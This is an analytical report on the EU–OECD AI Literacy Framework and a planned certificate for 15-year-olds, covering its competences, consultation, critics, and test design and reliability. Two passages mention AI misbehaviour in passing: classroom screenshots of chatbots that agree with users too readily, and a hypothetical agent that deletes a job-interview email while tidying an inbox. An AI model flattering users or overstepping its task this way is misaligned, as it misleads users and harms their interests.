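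The school certificate could still have some use for employers. Because Article 4 requires them to take account of their staff's education and training, a company that hired a former pilot student could skip the basics and start training with the systems the new employee will use. But it would first need to know what the student had done to earn the certificate.

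## What does the EU–OECD framework expect students to know and do?

The certificate is to draw on the 19 competences of the AILit Framework. Each competence combines something a student can do, such as deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer, with the understanding needed to do it well. The framework sets no ages, teaching hours or pass marks, so the Commission still has to decide how many of the competences a 15-year-old should master.

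According to the European Commission, AI literacy is the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need "to thrive in a world influenced by AI". It should enable students to engage with AI, create with it, manage it and shape it, while judging its benefits, risks and ethical implications. "Durable" means the skills should outlast today's tools. That is sensible, since a lesson on one chatbot's menus could be out of date within a year. "Thrive" is less helpful, because examiners can't assess whether a 15-year-old will thrive.

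The OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the final text, stresses that being able to operate AI tools is not the same as AI literacy. For example, a student who has a chatbot write his homework every evening may not know why it makes mistakes.

### How do knowledge, skills and attitudes fit together?

The framework has 17 statements of knowledge, seven skills and six attitudes. The knowledge covers how AI works, the human choices behind it, what it can and can't do, and its role in society. Six of the skills are familiar from other subjects: critical thinking, creativity, problem solving, communication, collaboration, and awareness of oneself and others. The seventh, computational thinking, means breaking a problem into steps that a computer can handle. Students should also be reflective, responsible, curious, innovative, adaptable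 and empathetic.

Each competence combines some of the framework's knowledge, skills and attitudes. One competence, for example, concerns copyright. Suppose a student wants an AI-generated song in the style of a famous singer for the school play. She needs to know that developers may have trained the system on the singer's recordings. She needs the skill to work out whether to ask permission, give credit or do without the song. She also has to care enough about the singer's interests to act on her conclusion even if nobody checks.

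The online edition of the AILit Framework links this competence to the statement about training data. The English PDF links it to a general statement about types of AI system and lists the same skills and attitudes as for the competence two places earlier, which looks like a copying error. The error is small, but anyone who writes learning outcomes from the PDF could leave out the knowledge that students need most.

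Some of the knowledge in the framework is open to dispute. According to one statement, AI lacks "emotions, ethical reasoning, critical thinking, context and originality" and only simulates them. Researchers disagree about several items on that list, and the claim about originality gets harder to defend as the systems improve. A teacher can turn the disagreement into a good lesson, but a test with one correct answer might mark down a student who had thought about the question.

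The framework describes each competence at a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, for 57 descriptions in all. The levels aren't tied to ages or school years, because students start with very different experience of AI. It also acknowledges that teachers can't cover everything in equal detail. Even one lesson for each competence, at a single level, would take 19 lessons.

The four domains build on each other. Students start with engaging with AI, move on to creating and managing in parallel, and finish with shaping. The classroom examples have no age labels, but the ones below would suit lower secondary school (roughly ages 11 to 15).

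### Engage with AI

This is the largest domain, with seven competences. Students should be able to:

- notice where AI is at work and how it influences people;
- describe what AI systems do in a way that clears up common misconceptions;
- decide whether to accept, revise or reject what a system produces;
- examine how automatic recommendations can broaden or narrow a person's view;
- compare how AI systems use energy and natural resources;
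- explain how AI could amplify biases in society;
- analyse whether a use of AI fits ethical principles and human values.

The competence on misconceptions is mostly about language. At the basic level, students identify which phrases, such as "AI thinks", are misleading. At the advanced level, they explain how different systems work without giving them human traits. This matters because people who picture a chatbot as a person may trust it like one. The drafters were worried about AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. They cite a survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of media, in which 72% of US teenagers had tried one.

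At the intermediate level, students should be able to explain how unbalanced data can lead to biased and unfair results. An AI system that recognises faces learns from example photographs, and it tends to make more mistakes with the kinds of face it has seen less often. A hypothetical system might identify 99% of light-skinned people correctly but only 80% of dark-skinned people. If nine in ten of the people in the test are light-skinned, the system is right about 97% of the time overall. The company could truthfully advertise that figure without telling buyers that the system gets one in five dark-skinned people wrong. At the advanced level, students also ask whose interests a system serves.

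In one classroom example, students study screenshots of chatbots and apps to spot when the design is meant to persuade rather than inform them. With their teacher, they discuss "streak" counts that reward daily use, named characters, and answers that agree with the user too readily. The exercise covers two of the four aims that Mînzatu named, spotting manipulation and knowing when to switch off, and students can do it without access to an AI tool.

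### Create with AI

Students should be able to use AI to explore perspectives that build on their own ideas, and to use several kinds of AI system to turn ideas into pictures, models or prototypes. They should also be able to direct a system to give useful feedback, and to analyse how AI can protect or violate authenticity and intellectual property.

Useful feedback starts with the prompt, the instruction that a user types in. Students at the basic level compare two prompts about the same idea and explain why one works better. "Is my essay good?" will probably produce praise and a few general tips. "Find the weakest argument in my essay and don't rewrite anything" gives the student a specific weakness to fix herself. At the advanced level, students compare an early draft with a final version revised with AI feedback, mark which changes came from the tool and which were their own, and explain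 why they ignored some suggestions.

That last exercise is among the best in the framework because it makes students notice how much of their thinking they left to the chatbot. But it relies on students being honest, since a student who let the chatbot do everything could ask it to write the comments too.

A mathematics class could use ratios and proportions to design a three-dimensional model of a geometric garden. The students work out the measurements themselves and compare them with the ones an AI system suggests. At a scale of 1 to 50, for instance, a path two metres wide should be four centimetres wide in the model. If the system suggests two and a half centimetres, the students have to trust their own calculation.

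The European Commission summarises the domain as using AI "as a creative partner while maintaining human agency". The word "partner" fits poorly with the competence on misconceptions, since a student who has just learned not to say that AI "understands" may wonder why it can be a partner.

### Manage AI

Here students divide work between people and AI systems. They should be able to decide whether a task calls for AI, choose a suitable kind of system, break a problem into parts that a person or a machine could do, and keep checking how well the division of work is going.

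Choosing a suitable system requires some technical knowledge. A thermostat follows a rule that a person wrote, such as switching on the heating if the room is colder than 20 degrees. An image recognition system learns to tell cats from dogs by finding patterns in thousands of labelled pictures. Rules are easier to check and explain, but somebody has to be able to write them down. Learned patterns can deal with messier problems but can also fail in unforeseen ways. Students at the intermediate level compare the strengths and weaknesses of both approaches. At the advanced level, they argue for one or the other in a real case, or for not using AI.

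Under the framework, students should learn to decide whether to use AI at all. This part of the framework most clearly addresses the fear that AI literacy means teaching children to use AI for everything. In the classroom example, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and students walk to a corner labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice to classmates in other corners, and move if someone convinces them. Most students would probably choose "Human Only" for comforting a friend, but they might disagree about translating a menu. There's often no right answer, so a teacher assessing the exercise would have to listen to the students' reasons.

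When the European Commission presented the final text, it said that refusing AI or limiting its use could be a responsible and informed choice. This is easier to apply to single tasks than to AI as a whole. Many of the activities work offline or with material the teacher has prepared, but one basic exercise on creating with AI requires students to use an image generator themselves. A student who refused on principle to use AI at all could be quite AI literate and still fall short on some of the 19 competences. The Commission will have to decide whether such a student can get the certificate.

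### Shape AI

In the last and most technical domain, students investigate how a system should work, who it is for and what its limits are. They evaluate systems against set criteria, design systems with attention to the data, and improve them to benefit people and society.

Evaluating a system starts with deciding what counts as success. A music recommendation app might do well if people listen for longer, if they discover new artists, or if a jazz fan gets recommendations as good as a pop fan's. It can meet one of these standards and fail another. Students at the basic level choose their own criteria for such an app and compare its recommendations for people with different interests.

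The competence on data deals with how developers train a model. They collect examples and adjust the model to fit the patterns in them, so its later answers depend heavily on those examples. The classroom example for the advanced level is a survey about a class pet. Students draw a bar chart of their class's votes and compare it with the results for their year and the whole school. If 14 of 25 students in one class want a hamster but most of the school wants fish, a system trained only on the class's votes would recommend the wrong pet for the school.

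A ten-year-old could do that exercise, although it is labelled "advanced". At the same level of the next competence, teams design or modify a model that uses local environmental data to warn people with asthma about health risks, then test and refine it. That project suits older students with a confident computer science teacher. The Commission therefore can't simply require the "intermediate" or "advanced" level for the certificate, because the same label covers work of very different difficulty.

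The drafters don't expect students to develop commercial products. They say that students can take on the design domain once they have the competences of the other three, and that schools may need help from computer science teachers or outside partners. A certificate for ordinary 15-year-olds will probably cover some of how AI systems work and where their data comes from, but leave out most of the design work.

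### From a competence to a learning outcome

The 19 competences are too general for an assessment and would need much more detail. For example, the full wording of the competence on judging answers is "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected."

At the basic level, students understand why and how to check what AI produces. At the intermediate level, they check it for accuracy and relevance against sources they trust, with the purpose of the task in mind. In the classroom example, they plan a day out for a tourist in their home town, and their teacher gives them an AI-generated list of restaurants. They check whether each restaurant exists and is still open, and then whether a visitor would like it. At the advanced level, they also justify their decision.

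A learning outcome for the certificate might read as follows (an illustration, not the Commission's wording):

*Given a short AI-generated text and two reliable sources, a 15-year-old can identify the statements that the sources contradict or do not support, and can explain whether to accept, correct or reject the text.*

Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932, has three arches and is the oldest in the region. Both sources mention the three arches but give the year as 1923, and neither mentions any other bridge. A good answer would correct the year, keep the arches, and either drop the claim about age or look it up elsewhere. A student who only corrects the year has missed that the claim about age is unsupported, even though neither source contradicts it. A student who writes "reject it, because AI makes mistakes" has remembered a fact about AI but hasn't checked the text.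 That student would reject a correct text for the same reason, so some of the texts should contain no errors.

The illustration is also easier than real life because the students are given their sources. At home, they would have to find sources and decide which to trust. A learning outcome that included the search would be more useful but harder to mark fairly. The Commission will have to make dozens of choices like this one, for each competence in the certificate.

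An official lesson already covers this competence. According to the AILit Framework's *What is an AI Literacy Exemplar?*, it is for students aged 12 to 16 and takes one to two hours. In the framework's teacher's guide, *AI Literacy in Practice*, the class first guesses which of two diagrams of a scientific process was made by a person and which by an AI system. The students then write prompts, improve the results and cite sources, and may also make a science poster. At the end, each student describes an AI error and how they corrected it.

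That last task works only if the system makes an error that the student can find. As the tools improve, more students will have no errors to report or will miss the subtle ones. A text with planted errors, like the one about the bridge, avoids this problem because it gives every student the same errors to find.

### How did the draft become the final text?

The Commission and the OECD collected comments on the May 2025 draft until the end of October. Finnegan (2025), in *From Draft to Dialogue*, reported that more than 1,200 people took part in over 50 consultations and that more than 800 people from 97 countries answered an online survey. Of the respondents, 84% said the draft met a real need and 81% said they were likely to use it.

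These figures are encouraging but don't show what teachers in general think, because people who comment on a draft about AI literacy tend to be already interested in it. Finnegan also belonged to the CodeAI team that worked on the text. Of the roughly 800 people surveyed, 41% were teachers, 3% were young people (about two dozen) and 1% were parents (about eight).

Education ministries from 11 EU countries also took part: Belgium (for Flanders), Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. They haven't promised to join the pilot, but they know the framework. No German ministry is on the list. KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) credits the Stifterverband, a German association that promotes education and science, with coordinating comments from Germany and translating the final text.

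The expert group had 12 members over the course of the project. Five worked in the EU:

- Romina Cachia of the Commission's Joint Research Centre;
- Kari Kivinen of the European Intellectual Property Observatory;
- Lidija Kralj, an independent expert from Croatia;
- Thierry Viéville of the French research institute INRIA;
- Florian Rampelt of the Stifterverband and KI-Campus.

Four came from the United States: Victor Lee of Stanford University, Pati Ruiz of the non-profit Digital Promise, Joseph South of the educators' association ISTE+ASCD, and Tara Nattrass of the computer maker Lenovo, who left in March 2025. The others were Cathy Adams of the University of Alberta in Canada, and Victor Koleszar and Emiliano Pereiro of Ceibal, Uruguay's agency for technology in education. The text describes none of the 12 as a practising schoolteacher.

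According to Petkova's *AI literacy framework for primary and secondary education*, a set of Commission slides, the draft had 22 competences. The final text has 19. The drafters added the three levels for each competence because teachers and others had asked for a progression. They also gave more space to reflection, emotional well-being and the environmental impact of AI. Many of those consulted had found the draft too positive about AI and wanted more scepticism. The OECD's PISA Governing Board, where member countries oversee the test, approved the text on 8 April 2026, ten weeks before the launch.

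The fourth domain also changed its name, from "designing AI" in the draft, as the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform records, to "shape AI". The new name may reflect a wish, raised in the consultation, for students and teachers to shape AI and not only consume it. It is also less ambitious, because designing a system suggests building one, whereas a student can help to shape the school library's AI system by pointing out that it ignores books in Turkish. One of the domain's four competences still begins with "designing", however.

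### How much influence did technology companies have?

CodeAI, formerly Code.org, did much of the work. The OECD and European Union name seven of its staff who handled project management, research, drafting and consultation. The Commission paid part of the cost and contributed expertise.

Education researchers Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025) asked in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push* who stands to profit from more AI in education. They pointed to TeachAI, a project whose community contributed to the framework and whose advisory committee includes Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. TeachAI lists the framework among its projects in *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter*. Code.org, which helped to found TeachAI, has received large donations from technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. Such companies have an obvious interest in lessons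 that make students familiar with their products.

The Commission and the OECD did not reply to this in the final text. Their summary of the consultation covers five themes, and the influence of companies isn't one of them. They name the people involved and their employers, which lets readers look for conflicts of interest, but they don't list CodeAI's donors.

The framework's content offers some reassurance that it isn't meant to sell chatbots. It includes an exercise on the tricks that keep people using them and a warning that training data may include material "obtained in unethical or nonconsensual ways". Students also learn about the energy that AI uses and about tasks for which they shouldn't use it.

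Influence can also be less obvious. To show how common AI is among young people, the drafters cite a survey by Google and the youth agency Livity, in which 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 used AI tools at least a few times a week. The Commission's launch page gives a figure of 68% for teenagers who use AI. The surveys may have asked different questions, but a company that sells AI is not the ideal source for the higher figure. One of the official activities, AI for Oceans, is Code.org's own product. It is a good, free game in which children train a system to recognise sea creatures and rubbish. But if most of the certificate's material came from the organisation that helped to write the framework, the Commission would have few independent ideas to compare it with. It could avoid this by inviting other suppliers into the pilot and publishing who pays them.

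### What else do critics say?

Couture and colleagues also found the idea of AI literacy ill-defined. The definition in the final text is still vague, but the descriptions of the three levels are much more concrete, and a teacher can tell from them what a student should do.

Their complaint about teachers is weaker. In preliminary research on the draft, they counted 10 mentions of teachers and 9 of schools, against 442 of AI and about 126 of learners and students. They took this as a sign that teachers had no major role. But a text about AI literacy will naturally mention AI a lot, and the draft also used the word "educators". The table of contents in a copy of the European Commission draft lists a section on "The Role of Educators". The final text has about two pages on teachers, including a warning that new duties without time and training would add to their workload.

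They thought the consultation came too early for teachers and the public to give informed opinions. By May 2025, anyone with an internet connection had been able to try a chatbot for two and a half years, so people had experience to draw on. But teachers, the public and the drafters all had much less evidence about how AI affects children's learning over several years. That is a good reason to revise the framework regularly, but waiting for long-term evidence would have left schools without guidance while their students were already using AI.

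The most important objection is that the OECD imposes a single understanding of AI on school systems with different cultures. The drafters answer that the framework is voluntary and that they want countries to adapt it. That was a good answer in June 2026, but the certificate makes it less convincing, because a certificate is useful across borders only if it means roughly the same thing in Porto and in Tallinn. The more each country adapts the outcomes, the less an employer or a school abroad can learn from the certificate. If the Commission insists on a common standard to prevent this, it will create the uniformity critics warned about, at least in the schools that take part.

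### How does it compare with UNESCO's framework and DigComp?

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published an AI competency framework for students in 2024. It has 12 competences in four strands: a human-centred mindset, ethics, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Its three levels are "understand", "apply" and "create". The AILit drafters say UNESCO's work influenced their international focus and led them to consider separating what students should learn from what teachers can do to help.

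UNESCO's framework puts more weight on how people build AI. Two of its four strands are largely technical, compared with one of the AILit Framework's domains, and at the highest level students adapt or create AI tools themselves. That suits a country with plenty of computer science teachers, but would be ambitious for a voluntary certificate at 15. Both frameworks include deciding whether to use AI, but in UNESCO's this comes up mainly when students plan a system and ask whether AI is a legitimate way to solve the problem. The AILit Framework also covers ordinary situations that students are more likely to face, such as writing an essay or looking for comfort after an argument.

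DigComp 3.0, the EU's framework of digital competences, is for citizens of all ages. Its 21 competences fall into five areas, which range from finding information to staying safe online. AI has no area of its own, and interface describes it as running through all five. An advantage is that people learn about AI along with other digital skills. A student who receives a fake video of a classmate, for example, needs to know about AI, privacy and how to report the video. But a framework for everyone, including pensioners who want to bank online, has less room to explain how developers train a model.

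The AILit framework and DigComp 3.0 should be easy to combine. Cachia, one of the AILit experts, also co-wrote DigComp 3.0, and many definitions in the AILit glossary come from DigComp. DigComp also has hundreds of detailed learning outcomes. The Commission now has to write similar statements for the certificate, and copying DigComp's format would save time.

The AILit Framework's coverage of wider risks is strongest on problems that were already familiar when drafting began, such as bias, false information, loss of privacy and environmental damage. It has much less on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. The glossary defines them, but none of the 19 competences mentions them. None of the 17 knowledge statements covers people losing their jobs to AI or developers losing control of a system.

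The framework's gap on agents matters most for a certificate that starts in 2027. The competence on accepting, revising or rejecting an answer works well when a chatbot produces text that a student can check before using it, but an agent may act before anyone has checked anything. If a student asks an agent to tidy up her inbox and it deletes an email about a job interview, checking the result afterwards may be too late. She needs to decide beforehand what the agent can see and delete, and when it must ask for her approval. The framework's closest match is its domain on managing AI, where advanced students set checkpoints and adjust the roles of people and machines. The Commission could build an outcome about agents on that competence without changing the framework.

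## How could AI literacy be tested at age 15?

The Commission has promised to specify what students should learn about AI and to advise on how to assess it. Someone still has to write a test, try it out, translate it and decide how many correct answers earn a certificate. Test developers have done this for reading and mathematics for decades. AI literacy is harder to test because the technology changes while they are writing the questions, and because any student with a phone can get the answers from a chatbot.

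### From learning outcome to certificate

| Step | What it involves | Who has taken it on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning outcomes | Deciding what a 15-year-old should know and be able to do | The Commission |
| Assessment guidance | Advising on how to find out whether students have reached the outcomes | The Commission |
| Questions | Writing several for each outcome, with rules for marking them | Nobody yet |
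| Trials | Trying the questions on students and dropping the bad ones | Nobody yet |
| Pass mark | Deciding which score is good enough | Nobody yet |
| Translation | Producing equivalent versions in up to 24 official languages | Nobody yet |
| Delivery | Organising computers, supervision and marking | Nobody yet |
| Quality checks | Checking the markers, comparing countries, hearing complaints | Nobody yet |

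The promises that EUbusiness reported cover the first two rows. A pilot implies that somebody will do at least some of the rest, but the Commission hasn't said who. It could write a test itself, leave that to each country, or hire specialists, as the OECD does for PISA. After a competitive tender, the OECD chose the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) to develop and run the 2029 round.

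If the certificate had ten learning outcomes, a test with three questions on each would need 30 questions. Test writers would have to produce many more, because some questions will turn out to be flawed and students who sit the test on Monday will tell those who sit it on Tuesday what was on it.

A trial shows which questions are bad. A few hundred students answer the questions, with no consequences for them. For each question, the developers work out how many students got it right and whether those students also did well on the rest of the test. If 97% of students spot the wrong year in the text about the bridge, the question is so easy that it doesn't separate those who can check a text from those who can't. If strong students do no better on a question than weak ones, the wording or the official answer is probably flawed.

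*From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* (2026), which tested more than 1.8 million vocational students on generative AI, included a question that only 8% of them answered correctly. If it had four options, guessing would have produced 25%, so one of the wrong answers must have been very tempting. Getting the question right also correlated only weakly with the total score (0.16). The researchers kept it because its content was important and their sample was large. The second reason is weak, since a large sample only makes it more certain that the question works badly. One poor question does little harm in a survey, but it could make a student miss the pass mark for a certificate.

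Translation can also change how hard a question is. An English test might include a question about why calling a chatbot "he" is misleading. In German, the noun "Chatbot" is masculine, so "er" (he) is correct grammar, and a translator would have to find a different example. The developers would then need to try out the German version separately.

The test costs more to run if students write their answers instead of ticking boxes. If 10,000 students each wrote two short answers, and a teacher took one minute to mark each answer, the marking would take about 330 hours. A second teacher should also mark some of the answers to check that both apply the same standard.

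These steps take the OECD several years. It published a first draft of its framework for testing media and AI literacy in 2026 and will give the test in 2029, with a pilot study and a field trial in between. The Commission has less than a year, so it could use its own pilot as the field trial and set the pass mark after seeing students' answers. The first students would wait for their results, but that is better than failing them on untested questions.

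### Self-rating

The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask people to rate their own. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The researchers gave teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan 15 statements of this kind, along with 25 multiple-choice questions. Among the 288 who completed both parts, self-ratings correlated only weakly with measured knowledge. Some people overestimated their knowledge, some underestimated it, and some were about right. One group among those who had never studied AI literacy rated themselves low and scored low.

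The participants were adults who volunteered from among more than 2,000 people invited, so the study can't show how well 15-year-olds judge themselves, though there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better. The teachers also had nothing to gain from a high rating, since everyone received the same gift card, worth about $6.60. Students would have a good reason to tick "strongly agree" 15 times if that could earn them a certificate.

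Self-ratings are still useful to a teacher who compares them with test results. A student who rates herself highly but scores badly may be the most likely to trust a wrong answer from an AI tool.

### Knowledge questions

A knowledge question has a correct answer. In one of the multiple-choice questions from Taiwan, teachers had to pick which of four tasks about a video game called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correct choice was brainstorming new outfits for the characters. The other three, such as listing the characters' abilities, called for accuracy.

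Thirty questions like this fit into one lesson, and a computer can mark them immediately. But many chatbot apps don't show users the temperature setting, so a student who uses a chatbot sensibly every day could get this question wrong. Memorising the definition could be enough to get it right, even for a student who never checks a chatbot's answers.

Researchers have written many AI literacy tests, but Zhang and colleagues found that only a few had been thoroughly evaluated. One of these is the AI Literacy Concept Inventory, which its developers tried with 981 middle school students. Middle school students in the United States are usually aged 11 to 14, slightly younger than the Commission's target group. Another test, AICOS, is for both education and the workplace, and its developers tried it with 514 people. The Commission could borrow questions from tests like these, but it would have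 to try them again with European 15-year-olds.

Even a good knowledge test does not measure whether students act on what they know. Nearly all students might know that chatbots invent sources, while few look the sources up before handing in an essay. To measure whether students check sources, examiners have to set a task that includes some to look up.

### Tasks in a simulated setting

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) has tested students in this way since 2013. It surveys students in their eighth year of school, mostly aged 13 or 14, and its latest round was in 2023. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)88* (2025) lists ICILS as the source of data on digital skills in the EU's plan on basic skills.

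Students taking ICILS work with imitations of everyday software, such as an email program and a web browser. They do a series of short tasks that lead up to a longer one. In one first-round example, they made a poster advertising an after-school exercise programme. Markers judged it on several criteria, including whether the colours made the text easy to read and whether students had adapted the information for their readers instead of copying it.

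Such tests go out of date. In 2013, a good poster was evidence that a student could select information, rewrite it and lay it out, but an AI system can now do all three from a one-line prompt. Even the tasks for the 2023 round date from before the release of ChatGPT, so ICILS is a better model for test methods than for test content.

The OECD plans to bring the method up to date. In a sample task from Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating an Evolving Digital World*, the student plays a journalist. Her manager sends her a trending news story in a chat window and needs to know whether the newspaper can publish it. She then:

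1. opens the story in a simulated browser;
2. types in keywords and gets a page of search results;
3. opens other pages and looks at who wrote them and why;
4. reports whether the story is accurate, partly accurate or inaccurate, with the address of at least one page that supports her judgement.

In a possible last step, she uses a simulated AI system to write a social media post or create a picture for it.

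The developers will probably use a simulation instead of the real internet, so that every student can find the same pages. They can also record each student's steps, but these are hard to mark. A student who opens only one other page may be careless, or she may have recognised that page as the website of a reliable news agency and rightly stopped there.

Long tasks also leave time for fewer questions. In the 15 minutes a student might spend on the news story, she could answer ten multiple-choice questions on ten different subjects. If she misunderstands the story, she loses a large part of her marks. A sensible test for the certificate would combine both kinds of question, as the OECD plans to do.

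### What will PISA 2029 measure?

The news story comes from the draft of the PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy (MAIL) assessment. According to Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*, MAIL is that round's "innovative domain", a type of additional test that has accompanied reading, mathematics and science since 2012.

The draft defines media and AI literacy as the competences people need to deal "effectively, ethically and responsibly" with digital content, media platforms and AI systems. There are five:

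- reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly;
- accessing and using digital content and tools;
- analysing and evaluating what people and AI systems produce;
- participating and collaborating online;
- creating content.

The test will last an hour and the student questionnaire six minutes, according to the slides *PISA 2029 Media and AI Literacy Assessment*. The expert group recommends giving a quarter of the test (15 minutes) each to "analyse and evaluate" and "create", leaving half an hour for the other three areas. The test may include simulated social networks, search engines, email, photo editors, chatbots and image generators.

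The PISA 2029 MAIL Framework and the AILit Framework are close. Cathy Adams sits on both expert groups, and Petkova listed support for the PISA assessment among the Commission's next steps. But the test doesn't measure exactly what the AILit Framework describes, although one slide has the heading "The AILit Framework Develops & PISA 2029 MAIL Framework Assesses". MAIL covers much more about media, and the AILit Framework covers more about how AI systems work and their use outside the media. In one of the MAIL draft's sample tasks, students sort files into labelled folders, which needs no knowledge of AI. A country could do well in MAIL even if few of its students knew how developers train a model.

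More than 90 countries and economies will take part in PISA 2029, but they don't all have to take MAIL, the additional test. In 2022, 64 of 81 took the additional test on creative thinking, so some may also opt out of MAIL.

The MAIL results will probably come late, perhaps in early 2031, more than three years after the planned start of the certificate pilot. The OECD published the main results of the 2025 round in September 2026, and on the same timetable it would publish those for 2029 in September 2030. The creative thinking results came out about six months after the main ones, and the MAIL results might do the same.

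### Why can't PISA award the certificate?

The certificate would need its own test, even though the OECD is already developing one for the same age group. The OECD's test is part of PISA, which produces results for countries, and its methods are unsuitable for certifying individual students.

Most students never take the OECD's PISA test. In Germany, about 6,000 took part in 2022, less than 1% of the age group. The OECD could in theory test everyone, and in small countries such as Malta, most 15-year-olds already take part.

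Testing everyone would still not be enough, because students in PISA don't all answer the same questions. Suppose there are four hours of MAIL tasks and each student does one hour. Anna gets mostly news stories to check, while Ben gets mostly posts to write. If both solve half their tasks, nobody can say which is more AI literate, since Ben's tasks may have been harder. With results from thousands of students, the developers can work out how hard each task is and estimate how well the country's students would do on all four hours. But an estimate for Anna alone would be too rough to decide whether she passes.

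Students also have little reason to try hard on MAIL, because they get no mark or certificate. The AI Literacy Framework's *Shaping Future Success* describes MAIL as a survey to inform policy decisions, and low motivation may be acceptable for that purpose. If students could earn a certificate, many would prepare for the test, and countries where more schools offered preparation would rise in the rankings.

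PISA could still help indirectly. The OECD usually publishes some of its tasks, and the Commission could adapt them. The draft also describes low, intermediate and high levels for each competence, which the OECD will revise after the pilot study and the field trial. For instance, a student at the intermediate level of "analyse and evaluate" notices when someone presents accurate information in a misleading way, which is already close to a learning outcome.

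### How reliable does a pass mark need to be?

A certificate that students can fail needs a pass mark, unlike a survey. For example, a hypothetical test could have 30 questions worth one point each, and students would need 18 points to pass.

A panel of teachers could set the pass mark of 18 out of 30. In one common method, they picture a student who is only just good enough for the certificate and estimate the chance that this student answers each question correctly. If their estimates average 60%, the pass mark is 60% of 30, or 18.

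The standard deviation of the scores is 5, so about two thirds of students score within five points of the average. The test's reliability is 0.80, which means that 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between students. The rest comes from luck, such as a good guess, a bad night's sleep or a question on a lesson the student missed.

From these two numbers follows the standard error, the typical distance between a student's score on the day and her true level:

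standard error = 5 × √(1 − 0.80) ≈ 2.2 points

Her true level is the average she would get if she could take many equivalent tests without learning anything or getting tired.

A student whose true level is 20 should pass, but she fails if she scores 17 or less. Scores are whole numbers, so the dividing line is at 17.5, which is 2.5 points, or about 1.1 standard errors, below her level. If luck follows the usual bell curve, she will fail about 13% of the time. A student whose true level is exactly 18 will fail about 41% of the time, and one at 17.5 will fail half the time. A student at 15, who should fail, will pass by luck about 13% of the time.

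The reliability in *From School AI Readiness to Student AI Literacy* was lower, at 0.63. The table shows what would happen if the invented test had the same reliability.

| True level | Chance of failing at reliability 0.80 | Chance of failing at reliability 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 87% | 79% |
| 18 | 41% | 43% |
| 20 | 13% | 21% |
| 22 | 2% | 7% |

The researchers consider a reliability of 0.63 acceptable for a short test of a large population, which is reasonable because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 1.8 million students. But luck can decide the result for one student who takes the test once. At this reliability, a student whose true score is 20 would fail about one time in five.

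Adding questions of the same quality would make the test more reliable, but only slowly. Raising the reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 would take about 68 questions instead of 30. At a minute and a half each, the test would last an hour and 42 minutes instead of 45 minutes.

Schools could also let students retake the test. At a reliability of 0.80, a student whose true score is 20 would fail two equivalent tests in a row less than 2% of the time, but a student whose true score is 15 would have about a 25% chance of passing at least one. For a voluntary certificate, passing a student who should fail is probably better than failing one who should pass. Wrong passes would matter more if employers or schools began to use the certificate to select people.

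Another option is to print the score on the certificate with its margin of error. Few parents would read the margin, but a student with 17 points would have a record of that score.

### Questions that go out of date

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, "A chatbot can't look up today's news" was a correct answer. Within months it was wrong for some chatbots, and a student who gives it now has learned about AI from outdated material.

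Some of the OECD's sample tasks may become outdated in the same way. In one, students decide whether images are AI-generated and explain why. A few years ago, they could look for hands with six fingers, but image generators now rarely make that mistake, so a student who relies on it may conclude that a fake is real. Another sample task, in which students trace where a photograph came from, should stay useful for longer because methods such as reverse image search don't depend on mistakes in the image.

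Product names go out of date even faster. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues mention DALL·E as one of the image generators the assessment might include, but OpenAI had already replaced it in ChatGPT in 2025. The final test will presumably use invented products, which would avoid this problem and keep the OECD from advertising real ones.

The certificate test could include questions about principles, such as who profits if a person follows a recommendation. It seems better to also include some questions that will go out of date, and to replace them regularly. If the test left out everything that might change, students could answer it with common sense, and the certificate would show little about their knowledge of AI.

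If the test writers replaced ten of the 30 questions each year, the whole test would be new after three years. They would use the 20 old questions to keep the standard the same from year to year. If this year's students did as well on those 20 as last year's, but worse on the ten new questions than last year's did on the ten they replaced, the new questions would probably be harder, and the pass mark should come down a little. This works only if the old questions stay secret and remain as hard as they were. A question about AI agents, for example, might become easier because more students have used one.

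### Students who use AI during the test

A chatbot can answer nearly any knowledge question about AI in seconds. An AI agent can also operate a browser, so it could complete a simulated task for the student. If students took either kind of test at home, the certificate would not be reliable evidence of their AI literacy.

Schools could hold the test on site, with a teacher in the room, phones collected and computers that open only the test. They do this for other exams, but it requires staff and rooms, which a school may be reluctant to provide for a voluntary certificate.

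Banning AI from the test altogether would also leave out much of what the certificate is about, since students are supposed to show that they can use it well. The test could include its own chatbot. With a real one, two students could ask the same question and get different answers, only one of which contains an error to find. A chatbot with fixed answers would give every student the same answers to the same questions, but it couldn't respond to whatever a student types. Students could instead choose between several ready-made prompts and then judge the answers, which would test whether they recognise a good prompt but not whether they can write one.

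A project could cover what the test leaves out. Students would use any AI system they liked, then spend five minutes explaining to their teacher what they had changed and why. A student who had let the chatbot do everything would struggle to answer follow-up questions. For a class of 25, the conversations would take just over two hours, or about three lessons. Teachers would also have to apply the same standard to every student, both within a class and across schools.

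Schools might want an AI system to mark the written answers. The AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and sets strict requirements for documentation and human oversight. These requirements need not rule out AI marking, but meeting them would add another task to a short timetable.

### Can a test measure attitudes?

Examiners can't give points for the attitudes in the AILit Framework, such as curiosity and empathy, as they can for finding a wrong date. One statement the teachers in Taiwan rated was "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology." A student who wants a certificate will agree with it, whether or not it is true of them.

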